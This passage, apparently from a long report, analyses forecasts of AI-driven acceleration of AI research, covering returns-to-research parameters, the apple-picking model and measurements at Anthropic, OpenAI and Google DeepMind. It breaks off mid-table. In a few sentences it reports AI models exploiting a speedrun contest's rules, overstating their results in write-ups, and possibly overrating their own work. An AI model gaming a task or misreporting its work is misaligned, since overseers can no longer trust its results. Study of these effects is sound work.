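| Greenblatt (early 2025), corrected | Training efficiency | not estimated | 1.5 | 0.9, or 1.8 with Davidson's conversion |
| Forethought (March 2025) | Efficiency and capability | not estimated | 1 to 4 | 0.5 to 2 |
| Davidson and Houlden (2025) | Efficiency and capability | not estimated | not separated | 1.2 (0.4 to 3.6) |
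| Ho and Whitfill (late 2025), OpenAI inputs | Training efficiency | not estimated | 0.96 | 0.32 |
| METR (2026), middle values for labor and compute | Training efficiency | 0.3 to 1 | 0.9 to 3 | 0.2 to 0.7 |
| Tadepalli (2026), efficiency only | Efficiency when running | not estimated | 1.07 | 0.54 if experiments have half the weight |

Several of these nine estimates start from the same computer vision estimate, so they are not independent, and METR's values are educated guesses rather than measurements. The highest values of αr are all from estimates that include improvements in capability, so part of the disagreement comes from different definitions of a doubling of software.

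Suppose AI does all the research, compute is fixed, and the first doubling of S takes a month. Each later doubling takes 2^(β(1−αr)) times as long as the one before. The next table shows how much the differences affect the number of months S would take to rise about a thousandfold, or ten doublings, if software stayed far from its limits.

| αr | β = 0.3 | β = 0.5 | β = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.32 | 20 | 36 | 183 |
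| 0.9 | 11 | 12 | 14 |
| 1.2 | 8.4 | 7.5 | 5.8 |
| 1.8 | 5.3 | 3.9 | 2.3 |

At a β of 0.5, the thousandfold rise takes between about four months and three years. When αr is well below 1, β also matters a great deal. With an αr of 0.32, the rise takes less than two years if β is 0.3 and about 15 years if β is 1. A forecaster who expects progress to fade therefore needs a good estimate of β, which the historical data do not provide.

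When αr is close to 1, whether it is above or below 1 makes less difference at first. With a β of 0.5, the first ten doublings take 12 months at an αr of 0.9 and 7.5 months at 1.2. The difference then grows, with the next ten taking 17 months at 0.9 and less than four at 1.2. If software reaches its limits within the first ten doublings, the speed of the first doubling could matter more than whether αr is slightly above or below 1.

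### Experiments that could narrow the range

Ho and Whitfill think researchers have already learned most of what they can from existing data, and that new experiments would now be more useful. They suggest giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and measuring how much each improves the software. This would vary compute without varying labor, which never happened in the historical trend.

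Even a fairly rough result could help. Researchers with a tenth of the usual budget should progress 2.5 times more slowly if compute has a weight of 0.4, as Greenblatt guessed, and 4.6 times more slowly if it has a weight of two thirds. The experiment would have to last long enough for people to adapt, since researchers who suddenly lose most of their chips may need time to find projects that suit a smaller budget.

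A second set of experiments would test how well improvements found in small training runs work in larger ones. If small runs predict this well, a lab can make progress with less compute, so the compute bottleneck is weaker. The same experiments could show which improvements save more compute at larger scale, and therefore how much of the past growth in S came from bigger training runs.

Ho and Whitfill also want to measure how much software progress comes from data. Comparisons of published models cannot separate the effects of data and algorithms, but researchers could do so by training models with old and new algorithms on old and new data. If data plays a large role, a software intelligence explosion might be less likely, but AI could also improve data, for example by filtering it or writing new problems with checkable answers.

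The most informative experiments would be expensive, because testing whether an improvement works at the frontier takes a frontier-sized training run, which only a few companies can afford.

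## Whether humans and AIs face the same diminishing returns

The standard models use a single number, S, to record how far research has advanced. In these models, two labs with the same S and the same research effort make the same progress, regardless of whether humans or AI made the earlier improvements or are looking for the next one. Forecasters rely on this assumption when they estimate β from decades of human research and apply it to AI.

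*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* combines human researchers, AI and experiment compute into one quantity of research effort, and explicitly assumes that past progress affects all of them in the same way. Whitfill describes a related assumption behind the model with Wu, which is that once AI is good enough, a certain amount of computing power can run an AI that fully replaces a human researcher. Whitfill considers it an open question what happens when AI only partly replaces researchers.

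### The apple-picking model

*An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an algorithm to an apple tree that a person and a robot are picking together. The robot picks faster but reaches only the lower branches. It may therefore be able to pick many apples from one tree and none from another, even if both trees have the same number left. The model separately counts the remaining improvements within AI's reach and those that only humans can find.

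Let p be the share of all improvements that AI can reach. (Cunningham and Shetty call it λ, which here already means the parallelization exponent.) Spending on human research is x_H and spending on AI research is x_A. Humans find remaining improvements at rate h, and AI finds those within its reach at rate a. Then

share remaining = p × e^(−h·x_H − a·x_A) + (1 − p) × e^(−h·x_H)

which is the same as

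share remaining = e^(−h·x_H) × [1 − p + p × e^(−a·x_A)]

Human spending removes a constant percentage of whatever is left. AI spending shrinks the bracket, but never below 1 − p.

Suppose AI can reach half of the improvements and searches ten times as fast as humans for the same money, with h = 0.1 and a = 1 per million dollars.

| Spending | Found by humans alone | Found by AI alone |
|---|---|---|
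| $1 million | 10% | 32% |
| $2 million | 18% | 43% |
| $5 million | 39% | 50% |
| $7 million | 50% | 50% |
| $10 million | 63% | 50% |
| $20 million | 86% | 50% |

The best plan is to spend on AI until another dollar finds no more than a dollar of human research would, and then switch to humans. The switch comes at

x_A = (1/a) × ln[p(a − h)/((1 − p)h)]

In the example, this is $2.2 million of AI research, which finds 44 percent of the improvements. Humans would have needed $5.9 million to find as many, so AI saves $3.7 million. It saves this only once, since another $2.2 million of AI research would be worth just $0.9 million of human work.

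### One-time jumps and lasting acceleration

Cunningham and Shetty also connect their model to the standard equation, in which S^β is proportional to accumulated research when the starting level is small. Leaving out constants, their version becomes

S^β = h·x_H − ln[1 − p + p × e^(−a·x_A)]

The first term grows without limit as humans do more research, but the second can't exceed ln(1/(1 − p)), which in the example equals $6.9 million of human research. A constant β still describes human research but not AI research, because the returns to AI research fall to zero once the AI has found everything it can reach. In the standard models, better AI multiplies the rate of research effort for as long as the lab uses it, whereas here each generation of AI adds a fixed amount of research and then contributes nothing more.

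A single batch of AI-found improvements and a permanent doubling of research effort give similar leads at first, but the lead from the single batch shrinks as human research grows. Suppose human effort doubles every year, and a new AI model immediately finds as many improvements as humans will find in the coming year. After one year the lab is 0.58 years ahead of the old trend, the same lead it would have if AI had permanently doubled its research effort. After two years the lead is 0.32 years, compared with 0.81 for the permanent doubling, and after five years it is 0.04, compared with 0.98.

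New generations of models can keep the lead from shrinking. If each year's models contribute as much as human researchers do that year, the result is the same as permanently doubling total research effort. Cunningham and Shetty expect real progress to look smooth, because companies release models often, human discoveries give AI new things to improve, and AI also helps people with their research. A smooth trend in S would therefore not refute the model.

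They also consider AI that improves itself, where a model's reach depends on how many improvements humans and earlier generations of AI have found. Progress sustains itself if each extension of AI's reach uncovers enough improvements to make the next extension larger. The gains grow if each extension is 1.2 times as large as the last, but if each is only 0.8 times as large, all the later extensions together add just four times the first. The model therefore doesn't rule out a software intelligence explosion, but the outcome depends on how many improvements lie just beyond AI's current reach, and an r from human research does not measure that.

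A "growth spurt" in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* has a similar result for a different reason. If training consists of two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute and AI can improve only one, Amdahl's law limits the gain in overall efficiency to a factor of two. AI could also use up the gains in one process if that process is close to a natural limit. For example, low-level chip code that already runs at half its maximum efficiency can double in efficiency only once.

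### Evidence for a limit on AI's reach

Cunningham and Shetty cite several cases in which AI improved well-studied algorithms, mostly with fairly shallow changes. In March 2026, Andrej Karpathy let an agent work on a small language model for two days. It tried about 700 changes and kept about 20, which together cut training time by around 11 percent. Karpathy considered the gains real but did not consider the work groundbreaking research. One of the largest speed-ups on AlgoTune, a benchmark of numerical programs, was 142-fold, but it came from replacing ordinary Python code with calls to a standard library.

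Their estimate of how much research one generation of AI is worth is loose, ranging from a week to a month of professional work within the same article. The NanoGPT speedrun records are also weak evidence about depth. METR classified none of the first four AI-assisted records as deep, but found them similar to randomly chosen recent human records. Shallow and moderate ideas had produced about 21-fold of the contest's 31-fold speed-up, so a shallow change is not necessarily small.

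A better test compares what humans and AI achieve as spending rises. METR (2026) ran six models on the speedrun, starting from a record of 85.56 seconds and spending up to about $10,000 on each run. It defines the "expenditure horizon" as the budget at which humans catch up with AI. METR concluded that humans need about 16 hours, or $2,500, for each 1 percent improvement, based on interviews with two contributors and an AI's estimates of the work behind each record.

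The horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. The two oldest models made no real progress. METR's figures imply that GPT-5.5 gained about 0.9 percent for its first $2,300 and almost nothing afterwards. Claude Opus 4.8 gained 1.3 percent for its first $3,300 and only about 0.1 percentage points more by the end. At METR's human rate, $10,000 would produce a gain of about 4 percent.

On the same problem, human returns hardly fell, while the returns to AI research collapsed within a few thousand dollars of spending. The cost of a 1 percent gain from human research stayed about the same as training time fell from three minutes to one and a half, which implies a β close to zero over that range. METR doubts that this would hold over a wider range.

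The dollar comparison is less reliable than the shape of the curves. METR's human cost figure leaves out chips and much of the time contributors spent thinking, while experiments made up 70 to 90 percent of the AI's costs in most runs. If humans needed $10,000 for each 1 percent improvement, the horizon for Opus 4.8 would be $14,400 instead of $3,300. The starting program also included some AI-made improvements, which the model predicts would make further AI work less productive.

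Flattening curves alone are weak support for the model, because people may show them too. Bobadilla-Suarez (2026), in *Audit the Scaffold, Not the Checkpoint*, examined 401 software development sessions and found that the amount of changed code fell steadily from one saved version to the next. Programmers working before AI tools showed the same pattern. The paper's evidence on extra copies is more distinctive of AI. In a test of 30 agents from one model family, a majority failed on 23 of 55 tasks, and on at least one task all 30 failed. This suggests that λ is close to zero for problems the family can't solve, even if more copies help a lot on other problems.

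Another prediction is that a stronger generation of models should find improvements where the previous one stalled. *Fable is SOTA at CIFAR speedrun and specification gaming* reports this in a contest to train an image classifier quickly. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could not beat the existing program, but Anthropic's newer Fable model cut the time from 1.98 to 1.828 seconds. People had to regrade its work substantially because some of its apparent gains exploited the contest's rules.

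Mathematics shows that AI's reach can grow quickly. Cunningham and Shetty quote the mathematician Terence Tao as saying that AI had helped solve about fifty of Paul Erdős's problems, that about six hundred remained, and that the next big advance in the models might solve a few more. By August, METR's *Q: How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) could list AI-assisted solutions to three problems from older lists, including a counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture. It found no clear acceleration in seven public records of algorithm optimization, but noted that AI companies may keep such discoveries private.

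### What would count against the model

The expenditure horizon exists only if returns to AI research fall faster than returns to human research. If AI kept pace with humans at every budget, the curves would never cross and the model's central assumption would be wrong. METR notes that if this happened throughout frontier AI research, that research would count as automated under many definitions.

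The limit is also less sharp than the apple-picking equation suggests. In METR's test, three of the newer models kept improving as spending rose into the thousands of dollars, with roughly equal gains from each doubling. That pattern is a better fit for improvements getting gradually harder for AI than for a fixed boundary between possible and impossible ones.

An existing model can also achieve more with more reasoning. *AI4AI-Bench* (2026) asked agents to improve the training algorithms in ten research projects. At low reasoning effort, only 8 percent of submissions changed how the model learned, compared with 64 percent at high effort. The average score rose from 0.094 to 0.196, on a scale where the existing algorithm scores 0.1 and the best possible result is 1. Even at high effort, the agents on average closed only about a tenth of the gap between the existing algorithm and the best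 possible result.

Better tools may extend it too. In *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026) let an AI research agent repeatedly rewrite its own code. The resulting agent also did better on four benchmarks that had played no part in the rewriting, including one on weather forecasting. Srikanth and colleagues present this as a way to counter diminishing returns. The result shows that a lab can get more from AI research without waiting for a new model, but the rewriting could run out of improvements. Bobadilla-Suarez argues that an agent can avoid diminishing returns only while the set of changes it can reach keeps growing.

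All of these tests measure AI working alone. They are weaker evidence of how much AI helps human researchers, and that help could explain part of the estimated 1.7-fold speed-up at Anthropic. The tests also become outdated quickly. The Decoder, in *METR introduces a new metric to calculate exactly when AI agents become more expensive than humans*, points out that METR's test did not include Fable 5, GPT-5.6 Sol or Opus 5.

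### Smarter researchers and new easy gains

The apple-picking model normally assumes that humans can reach every improvement. If AI becomes better at research than any human, it may reach improvements that humans cannot, which past research would have left untouched. The historical β measures how hard ideas have become for people to find, so it would overstate how hard they are for such an AI to find.

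Someone who could read and understand the whole internet would see connections that no one else could. Much of what they found easy might have been nearly impossible for all earlier researchers. The same could happen again with each AI that is smarter than anything before it. If β is 0.5 and S has risen 100-fold, humans need ten times as much effort for each percentage gain as they did at the start. An AI with a large, untouched set of ideas could avoid much of that extra effort until it had used up the easiest ones.

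Better AI may not be equivalent to more copies of a human researcher, because perhaps no number of ordinary scientists could match a month of its work.

Davidson agrees that most of the progress after full automation will probably come from smarter AI rather than more copies. Davidson and Houlden try to include this in their model by converting intelligence into an equivalent number of researchers. In Davidson's illustration, a researcher one standard deviation more productive is worth three ordinary ones, which makes progress 1.5 times as fast. Each further standard deviation multiplies both figures by the same factors again, so six standard deviations would be equivalent to 729 ordinary researchers and make progress about 11 times as fast.

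Taken literally, the calculation assumes that adding copies keeps helping without limit, which Davidson considers unrealistic. But most of the "copies" represent greater intelligence, so the important assumption is that additional intelligence keeps helping at the same rate. Davidson hopes that the two unrealistic steps roughly cancel out.

This conversion is part of the upward adjustment that Davidson and Houlden make to r. Their median parameters imply that ten times the effective training compute makes AI researchers speed up progress 4 times as much. A check based on the AI 2027 survey and an estimate by Ryan Greenblatt gave a factor of only 2.2. On a logarithmic scale, that effect is a little over half as large, so their estimate of r may be too high. But under Davidson's other assumptions, the lower figure would mean that doubling training compute helps less than doubling the number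 of copies of the existing model, which Davidson thinks is wrong.

This adjustment accounts for the value of intelligence within the human range, but not for the possibility that AI beyond that range would find a new supply of easy improvements. Davidson suggests checking whether the very best researcher's advantage over the tenth best is larger than the gaps lower down would predict. If the best researcher finds ideas that nobody else can, the returns to intelligence should rise toward the top. Davidson guesses that they would, which would raise r.

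*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* instead estimates how much research effort increases with each point on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI benchmarks. With a historical r of about 1, each point would have to add about 15 percent for progress to keep accelerating without growth in other inputs. Spreading Anthropic's reported fourfold productivity gain over 16 points gives about 9 percent per point, and the paper describes the fourfold figure as very likely too high.

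If r were 2 for AI researchers because they found new easy gains, the threshold would fall to about 8 percent, so 9 percent would be enough. According to the paper, the gain per point is also likely to be increasing. In a note on the paper, METR (2026) calls the effect of AI capability on algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model and does not rule out a long, rapid acceleration.

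### Research that needs less compute

Labs choose research projects that suit the labor and compute they have. If AI made labor abundant while compute stayed scarce, labs could turn to work that needs more thought and fewer experiments. An estimate of the labor weight, α, based on today's research would then understate the speed-up.

Suppose one kind of research has an α of 0.4, and another has an α of 0.8 but is only half as productive at today's mix of labor and compute. A lab would choose the first today. With 100 times the labor and the same compute, the first would yield 6.3 times today's research effort, and the second 20 times. The lab should switch once labor has grown about sixfold. If r is 1.5 for both, the switch raises αr from 0.6 to 1.2, so progress that would have faded could accelerate.

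This requires that thinking can replace testing. Cunningham (2025), in *Landscape Shrouded in Clouds*, argues that whether it can depends on how structured the possible designs are. If each design's performance were random, nobody could predict it without an experiment, and AI would not help. If similar designs perform similarly or follow a theory, a good researcher can rule out many of them in advance. Researchers may also need to see many experiments before they can predict the result of the next one, in which case compute would still limit how fast they improve.

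Past progress gives mixed evidence about whether compute will stay important. Large training runs account for many of the biggest known savings, which suggests that it will. But *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* suggests that this may be partly because labs expected more compute every year and had little reason to look for methods that work without it. Some research already needs little compute. In the speedrun, METR's two interviewees each spent only about $3,000 to $4,000 on chips across all their records, and one said that ideas were the bottleneck.

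The shift mainly affects α and the speed-up, but it could also temporarily change the other parameters. Neglected research directions may have easier improvements left, which would lower β. Spreading workers across more directions would also reduce duplication and raise λ. Neither effect would last if the new directions were narrow.

### Learning only when retrained

Human researchers learn while they work on a hard problem, but current language models may acquire deep new skills only when developers train the next version. An AI that thinks 200 times as fast as a person might therefore do routine research extremely quickly, using skills it already has, yet make slow progress on work that requires one new skill after another. So research might not speed up much even if AI did all of it.

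Suppose 80 percent of research uses skills that AI already has and becomes 100 times as fast, while the rest requires new skills and goes no faster than before. Research as a whole would be 4.8 times as fast. The slow part makes the initial speed-up smaller but doesn't change β. More copies would add little to that part, so its λ would be close to zero until the next model arrived. The need for new skills would also explain why each generation in the apple-picking model has a limited reach.

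One reply is that AI with this weakness would not have fully automated AI research, because people would still be better at finding new approaches. But the objection is about speed, and a series of models could eventually make every discovery without human help while still needing a new training run for each important lesson. A stronger reply is that AI able to automate everything within the current approach could probably find a faster way of learning. The limit could then disappear suddenly, and a forecast based on the earlier pace would greatly underestimate progress.

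Evidence on how well current models learn is mixed. A benchmark based on a complex board game suggests that AI struggles to learn from experience (Epoch AI, *The Epoch Brief*, 2026). But The Decoder reports that Opus 5 scored 30.2 percent on ARC-AGI-3, where AI must work out unfamiliar games by trial and error, and solved five tasks that every earlier model had failed. Learning a game's rules is much easier than developing a new research skill, but it does not require retraining.

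## What AI-assisted research has shown so far

By late 2026, researchers had measured AI's effect on AI research at several stages, from faster work to better models. Experiments that time people with and without AI measure task speed, which is s in Amdahl's formula. Staff surveys are mostly meant to estimate labor acceleration, the increase in L. Records of model performance measure realized progress, which is growth in S, or in effective compute if training runs were also growing.

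### METR's experiments on task speed

The best-known experiment is *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR. Sixteen developers listed 246 tasks in software projects they knew well, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI use. Tasks took 19 percent longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save 24 percent of the time, and afterwards they believed it had saved 20 percent.

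Newer data in METR's *February 2026 progress report* (2026) put the speed-up at between 1.04 and 1.2 times. METR thinks these figures are too low because developers who expected a lot of help from AI were less likely to take part. The experiments covered ordinary software development, and researchers who write short programs for a single experiment may gain more than people who maintain a large project.

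Even a much larger speed-up might not add much to a year's progress. Suppose AI permanently doubles the speed of all research labor at a lab. If labor has an exponent of 0.5, research effort rises to 1.41 times its previous level. If research effort was already doubling every year in a steady state, the lab makes 1.27 trend-years of software progress in the first year and 1.12 in the second. If software accounts for half of AI progress, overall progress in the first year is 1.14 times the usual amount.

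If AI doubles only the speed of coding, and coding takes half of researchers' time, that figure falls to 1.05. If coding is 1.2 times as fast, the top of METR's newer range, the figure is about 1.02, which is too small an effect for any existing measure of AI progress to detect.

### Estimates by Anthropic's staff

Anthropic's employees report much larger gains. In company surveys, their estimate of how much AI sped up their coding rose from 1.25 times to 4 times in the seven months to April 2026. In informal Slack polls in October, employees said on average that the company's most capable internal model made them about 12 times as fast at their own work. METR treats those polls as very loose evidence.

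The developers in METR's first experiment thought AI had sped them up when it had slowed them down, so self-reports can be badly wrong. Employees may also count work they would not have done without AI. One Anthropic researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that they now try far more ideas. If the skipped experiments were the least promising, running 12 times as many produces less than 12 times the value.

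Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead thought in August that the employees probably overestimated the speed-up, but they took the trend more seriously because a constant bias would not explain why the estimates kept rising. Estimated uplift minus 1 had grown from 0.25 to 3, doubling about every two months. They lengthened the doubling time to 3.5 months because Anthropic's Mythos Preview model was above the company's long-run trend. Kokotajlo's figure is five months, partly because he deferred to colleagues who thought growth was slower.

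The October polls would continue the trend, since going from 3 to 11 in six months is a doubling every 3.2 months. But the polls covered all of a person's work, whereas the surveys covered coding.

Anthropic has also estimated the share of its research that its AI model, Claude, leads with only high-level human supervision. Chan and colleagues report that this share rose from 1 percent in March to 26 percent in August 2026. It corresponds most closely to f, the automated share of the work. If Claude did that 26 percent instantly and nothing else changed, Amdahl's law would give a labor acceleration of only 1.35. The employees' higher estimates could still be right, because AI also helps with work that people lead. The 26 percent comes from ratings by Anthropic's own models, which may overrate their own work.

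Counts of output measure research labor less directly. Infobae reported in *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (October 2026) that Anthropic engineers each contributed over 45 times as much code per day as in 2024. Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues (2026) found in *How employment is changing at Anthropic* that by August, AI agents working interactively with staff put in six hours for every hour an employee worked.

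Wilmers and colleagues describe human attention as the bottleneck. Even non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce, so multiplying L by the number of agent hours would greatly overstate labor acceleration. They also followed the same employees over time and found that they produced more as they adopted new AI tools. This rules out the possibility that more productive people just adopted AI first, but employees may have adopted it as their work was becoming easier to speed up.

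### Faster progress at Anthropic

The estimate that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled comes from METR's assessment of the company, which is the closest look outsiders have had at realised progress inside a lab. METR staff worked there for eleven weeks between August and October 2026. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on compute, headcount, AI use and the benchmark scores of unreleased models, but did not try out those models.

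The main published evidence comes from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, called AECI. METR compared how fast the scores of Anthropic's models rose before and after October 2025, and its main estimate is that they rose 1.9 times as fast afterward. The 95 percent interval for this estimate covers uncertainty in each model's score but not in the choice of models or statistical assumptions.

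Other analysts of the scores have reached different conclusions. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a series of posts on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) found that a sudden jump with the Mythos model followed by a moderately faster trend also fits the scores well.

| Analysis of Anthropic's scores | Pace since the break, relative to before |
|---|---|
| METR, main analysis | 1.9 (1.5 to 2.8) |
| METR, other assumptions | 1.1 to 2.9 |
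| METR, including models from all developers | 1.4 |
| dprkay, jump followed by a new trend | 1.63, in addition to the jump |

METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers' models are included. The main analysis may understate the ability of Anthropic's earlier models, in which case some of the acceleration is not real. Or Anthropic may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do.

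Mowshowitz (2026) writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the public models alone could fit a single jump at Mythos with no change in trend, but the internal models released to staff since then do not fit that pattern.

Anthropic's own estimate was close to METR's. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) recounts that the company's public report in August put the speed-up from AI below a factor of 2. In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below 2 and considered a higher figure plausible. Anthropic's and METR's estimates are not independent, because METR relied on Anthropic's data.

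### Explanations other than AI assistance

METR confidently ruled out faster growth in Anthropic's training compute, the most obvious alternative explanation. Hiring and new training methods are harder to rule out, and one interviewee said hiring was probably the biggest factor.

In a late-2026 entry of *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist makes a good case that new methods explain the faster progress in AI. OpenAI's scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index started rising about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning models, which learn to work through problems step by step through large-scale reinforcement learning. Anthropic's scores show one similar break about a year later, so Anthropic may have got the same benefit from the same method. Few people credited AI assistance for OpenAI's break, because the AI agents of 2024 were not good enough to have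 caused it.

Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* supports the idea that a new method can speed up AI progress. Progress had accelerated on three of the four measures it examined. The best fit used separate trends for reasoning models and other models. Reasoning models showed a one-time jump and a trend two to three times as steep as that of other models.

In the standard equation, a new method like this makes S rise faster without more research effort. The faster pace can last as long as the method keeps producing easy gains. OpenAI's faster pace did not fade quickly after 2024, so a full year of faster progress at Anthropic does not prove that AI assistance caused it.

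METR agrees that other factors probably mattered a lot in late 2025. It subjectively estimates that AI causes about 80 percent of the current acceleration, and Anthropic's staff had no consensus on the figure. METR also saw evidence that Anthropic redacted, which gives readers who trust METR's judgment a reason to put some weight on its estimate. But nobody outside the two organizations can check whether that evidence separates the effect of AI assistance from that of a successful new training method.

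### Labor acceleration inferred from progress

Cotra, who works at METR but did not see the unredacted assessment, works backward from the twofold estimate. If AI doubles overall progress while compute grows as usual, software progress has to be about 2.5 to 3 times as fast. With equal weights on labor and compute, labor has to speed up by the square of that factor. Cotra widens the range to 2 to 3 to allow for uncertainty, which gives a labor speedup of 4 to 9 times. Cotra then raises the estimate to about 10 because several months of faster progress have already made the remaining improvements harder to find, and notes that this is close to the staff's estimate of 12.

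The last adjustment is for β, whose effect grows quickly under the standard equation. Suppose software progress runs at 2.5 times the old trend and research effort without AI doubles every year. AI has to multiply effort by 2.5 at the start, by 3.2 after three months and by 7.1 after a year. This requires a labor acceleration of about 6 at the start, 10 after three months and 50 after a year. Cotra's figure therefore fits about three months of AI-driven acceleration at this pace. If AI had been the main cause for a full year, its effect on labor would have to be far larger than even Anthropic's employees report.

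The match between 10 and 12 is encouraging, but it is weak evidence for either number. Cotra calls the 10 very uncertain, and a labor weight of 0.6 instead of 0.5 would lower the three-month figure to about 7.

In *Updates from METR report*, Davidson (2026) considers what METR's findings imply for each step of the feedback loop. Davidson's largest update is that a given gain in AI capability provides much more research labor than previously thought. The findings also count against the most extreme view of compute bottlenecks, in which extra labor hardly helps unless compute growth speeds up too. They do not test the more moderate view that compute would limit the speed-up to several times today's pace. If much of the acceleration came from sources other than AI, research effort must produce more progress than Davidson had thought.

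### OpenAI's pretraining loss

OpenAI's record of pretraining loss shows a much sharper break. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, and loss measures its prediction error. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026) reports the losses of OpenAI's models on a fixed set of the company's own code. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99, GPT-4 about 0.91, and a recent model about 0.76. The recent model had started to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics. Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, thinks many fundamental advances in pretraining could conceivably come in quick succession as soon as 2027.

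In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two straight lines to the pretraining loss data for METR. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast. Standard scaling laws, which relate loss to compute, would predict a gradual slowdown.

This does not mean that OpenAI's research became seven times as fast, because loss depends on effective compute, which combines larger training runs with better software. If effective compute had been growing 13-fold a year (METR's starting assumption for 2026) and each further fall in loss required the same proportional increase in effective compute, growth seven times as fast on a logarithmic scale would be 13^7, or 63 million-fold, a year. That is not believable, so the trend before 2026 must have been unusually slow.

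The early data points suggest the same. At 0.022 a year, loss would have fallen by about 0.07 between late 2022 and February 2026, less than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. Most of the improvement in that period apparently came from the early step from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4.

*Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020) found that loss fell with about the 0.05 power of training compute. If that held for OpenAI's code, 13-fold annual growth in effective compute would reduce loss by 12 percent a year, or about 0.1 at recent levels. Loss fell at about a fifth of this rate before the break and about one and a half times this rate after it. This is only a rough illustration, because the exponent comes from much older models and ordinary text, but it makes the break look more like a recovery from a slow period, perhaps with some acceleration as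 well.

In *gw's Shortform*, LessWrong user gw (2026) proposes a history that would produce this pattern, in which OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years and could then apply the research improvements from that period and its unused compute in a few quick steps. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the model that ended this period, code-named Spud, as two years of research coming to fruition at once. The timing fits. Spud dates from around March 2026, close to the break, and the five or six months until the next large model are long enough for a typical training run.

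On this account, human researchers made many of the discoveries before 2026, and the loss record shows when OpenAI used them. AI assistance could still have helped with the final steps. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) thinks a very large part of the acceleration in AI research comes from better compute efficiency rather than more compute. Outsiders would need the training compute behind each data point to test this. In *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, Raschka (2026) concludes more modestly from the same record that pretraining still has room to improve.

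Loss also measures only part of a model's ability. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining. Broader capability indexes do not show OpenAI's sharp break. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR researchers suggested in December that models may differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer reasoning. This could make improvements in loss a poor guide to gains in benchmark scores. METR presents the idea as a hypothesis in a lightly reviewed note.

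### Google DeepMind and the Epoch Capabilities Index

Google DeepMind reported no significant speed-up in its own AI progress, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026). Its internal capability index had risen at a steady rate even though AI wrote most of its production code. About 88 percent of code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute. One model, Gemini 4 Argon, scored above the trend, which the company credited to more compute and organizational investment.

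AI may have saved more than 12 percent of the work despite the 88 percent figure, because steering a change can take much less time than writing it. A steady index is also compatible with a sizable labor acceleration. In the earlier calculation, doubling the speed of all research labor raised overall progress in the first year to 1.14 times its usual amount. The best score on the public Epoch Capabilities Index had been rising about 14 points a year since September 2024, so this would add about two points. Google DeepMind's result is therefore weak evidence against a twofold labor acceleration but good evidence against a tenfold one.

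In an interview published on November 29, Google DeepMind's Koray Kavukcuoglu nevertheless called recursive self-improvement a major factor in recent gains, The News International reported in *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases* (November 2026). He may have been describing changes since the October report or using a broader definition of AI contribution. He gave no new measurement, so the October finding is still the better evidence about pace.

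Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* of November 11 reported that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had scored 174 on the index, five points above the previous record and ahead of the earlier trend. Five points is about four months of progress at 14 points a year. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied this score within about a week. Two strong models released close together are some evidence of faster progress across the industry, but they could also be a brief run above a steady trend. Anthropic's progress can also speed up more than the industry's, because part of its gain may come from catching up with methods that other labs already use.

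### Tests of AI's ability to do research alone

In direct tests of research ability, AI is still far from doing the work without people. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (October 2026), Epoch AI asked models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently found. Two models that had not seen the human method spent thousands of dollars on experiments. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 percent of the human method's gain, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 achieved 2 percent. Both models' write-ups overstated their results. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method.

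Kirgis and colleagues (July 2026) found a similar weakness in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* Agents did all the engineering on two unpublished research questions, but the researchers who had originally worked on them rejected both results. Chan and colleagues add that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's own debugging tasks, which experienced researchers can complete in hours or days.

AI does better when someone can check the answer quickly. Chan and colleagues cite cases where AI was more accurate than human experts at predicting which research ideas would work. In early results from P-Zero Research, Anthropic's Opus 5 matched expert humans at research taste, but only on tasks with verifiable answers.

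These results are compatible with AI greatly accelerating research labor. An AI that can't invent a good training method can still cut the time to set up an experiment from two days to an afternoon. The tests are mainly evidence about how close labs are to full automation, when better software would add directly to the research workforce. Epoch AI's test covers one problem, and its two clean results come from models that companies have since replaced, so it provides little evidence about how quickly the remaining gap will close.

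### Measurements that could detect a lasting acceleration

A single permanent jump in research effort and a lasting acceleration look similar at first. Suppose both start with software progress at 2.5 times the old trend, and research effort without AI doubles every year. After a single jump, the pace decays as described earlier. To keep the pace at 2.5 times the old trend, AI has to multiply research effort by a growing factor. The table compares the two cases, with equal weights on labor and compute.

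| One year after the start | Single jump in effort | Pace stays at 2.5 times trend |
|---|---|---|
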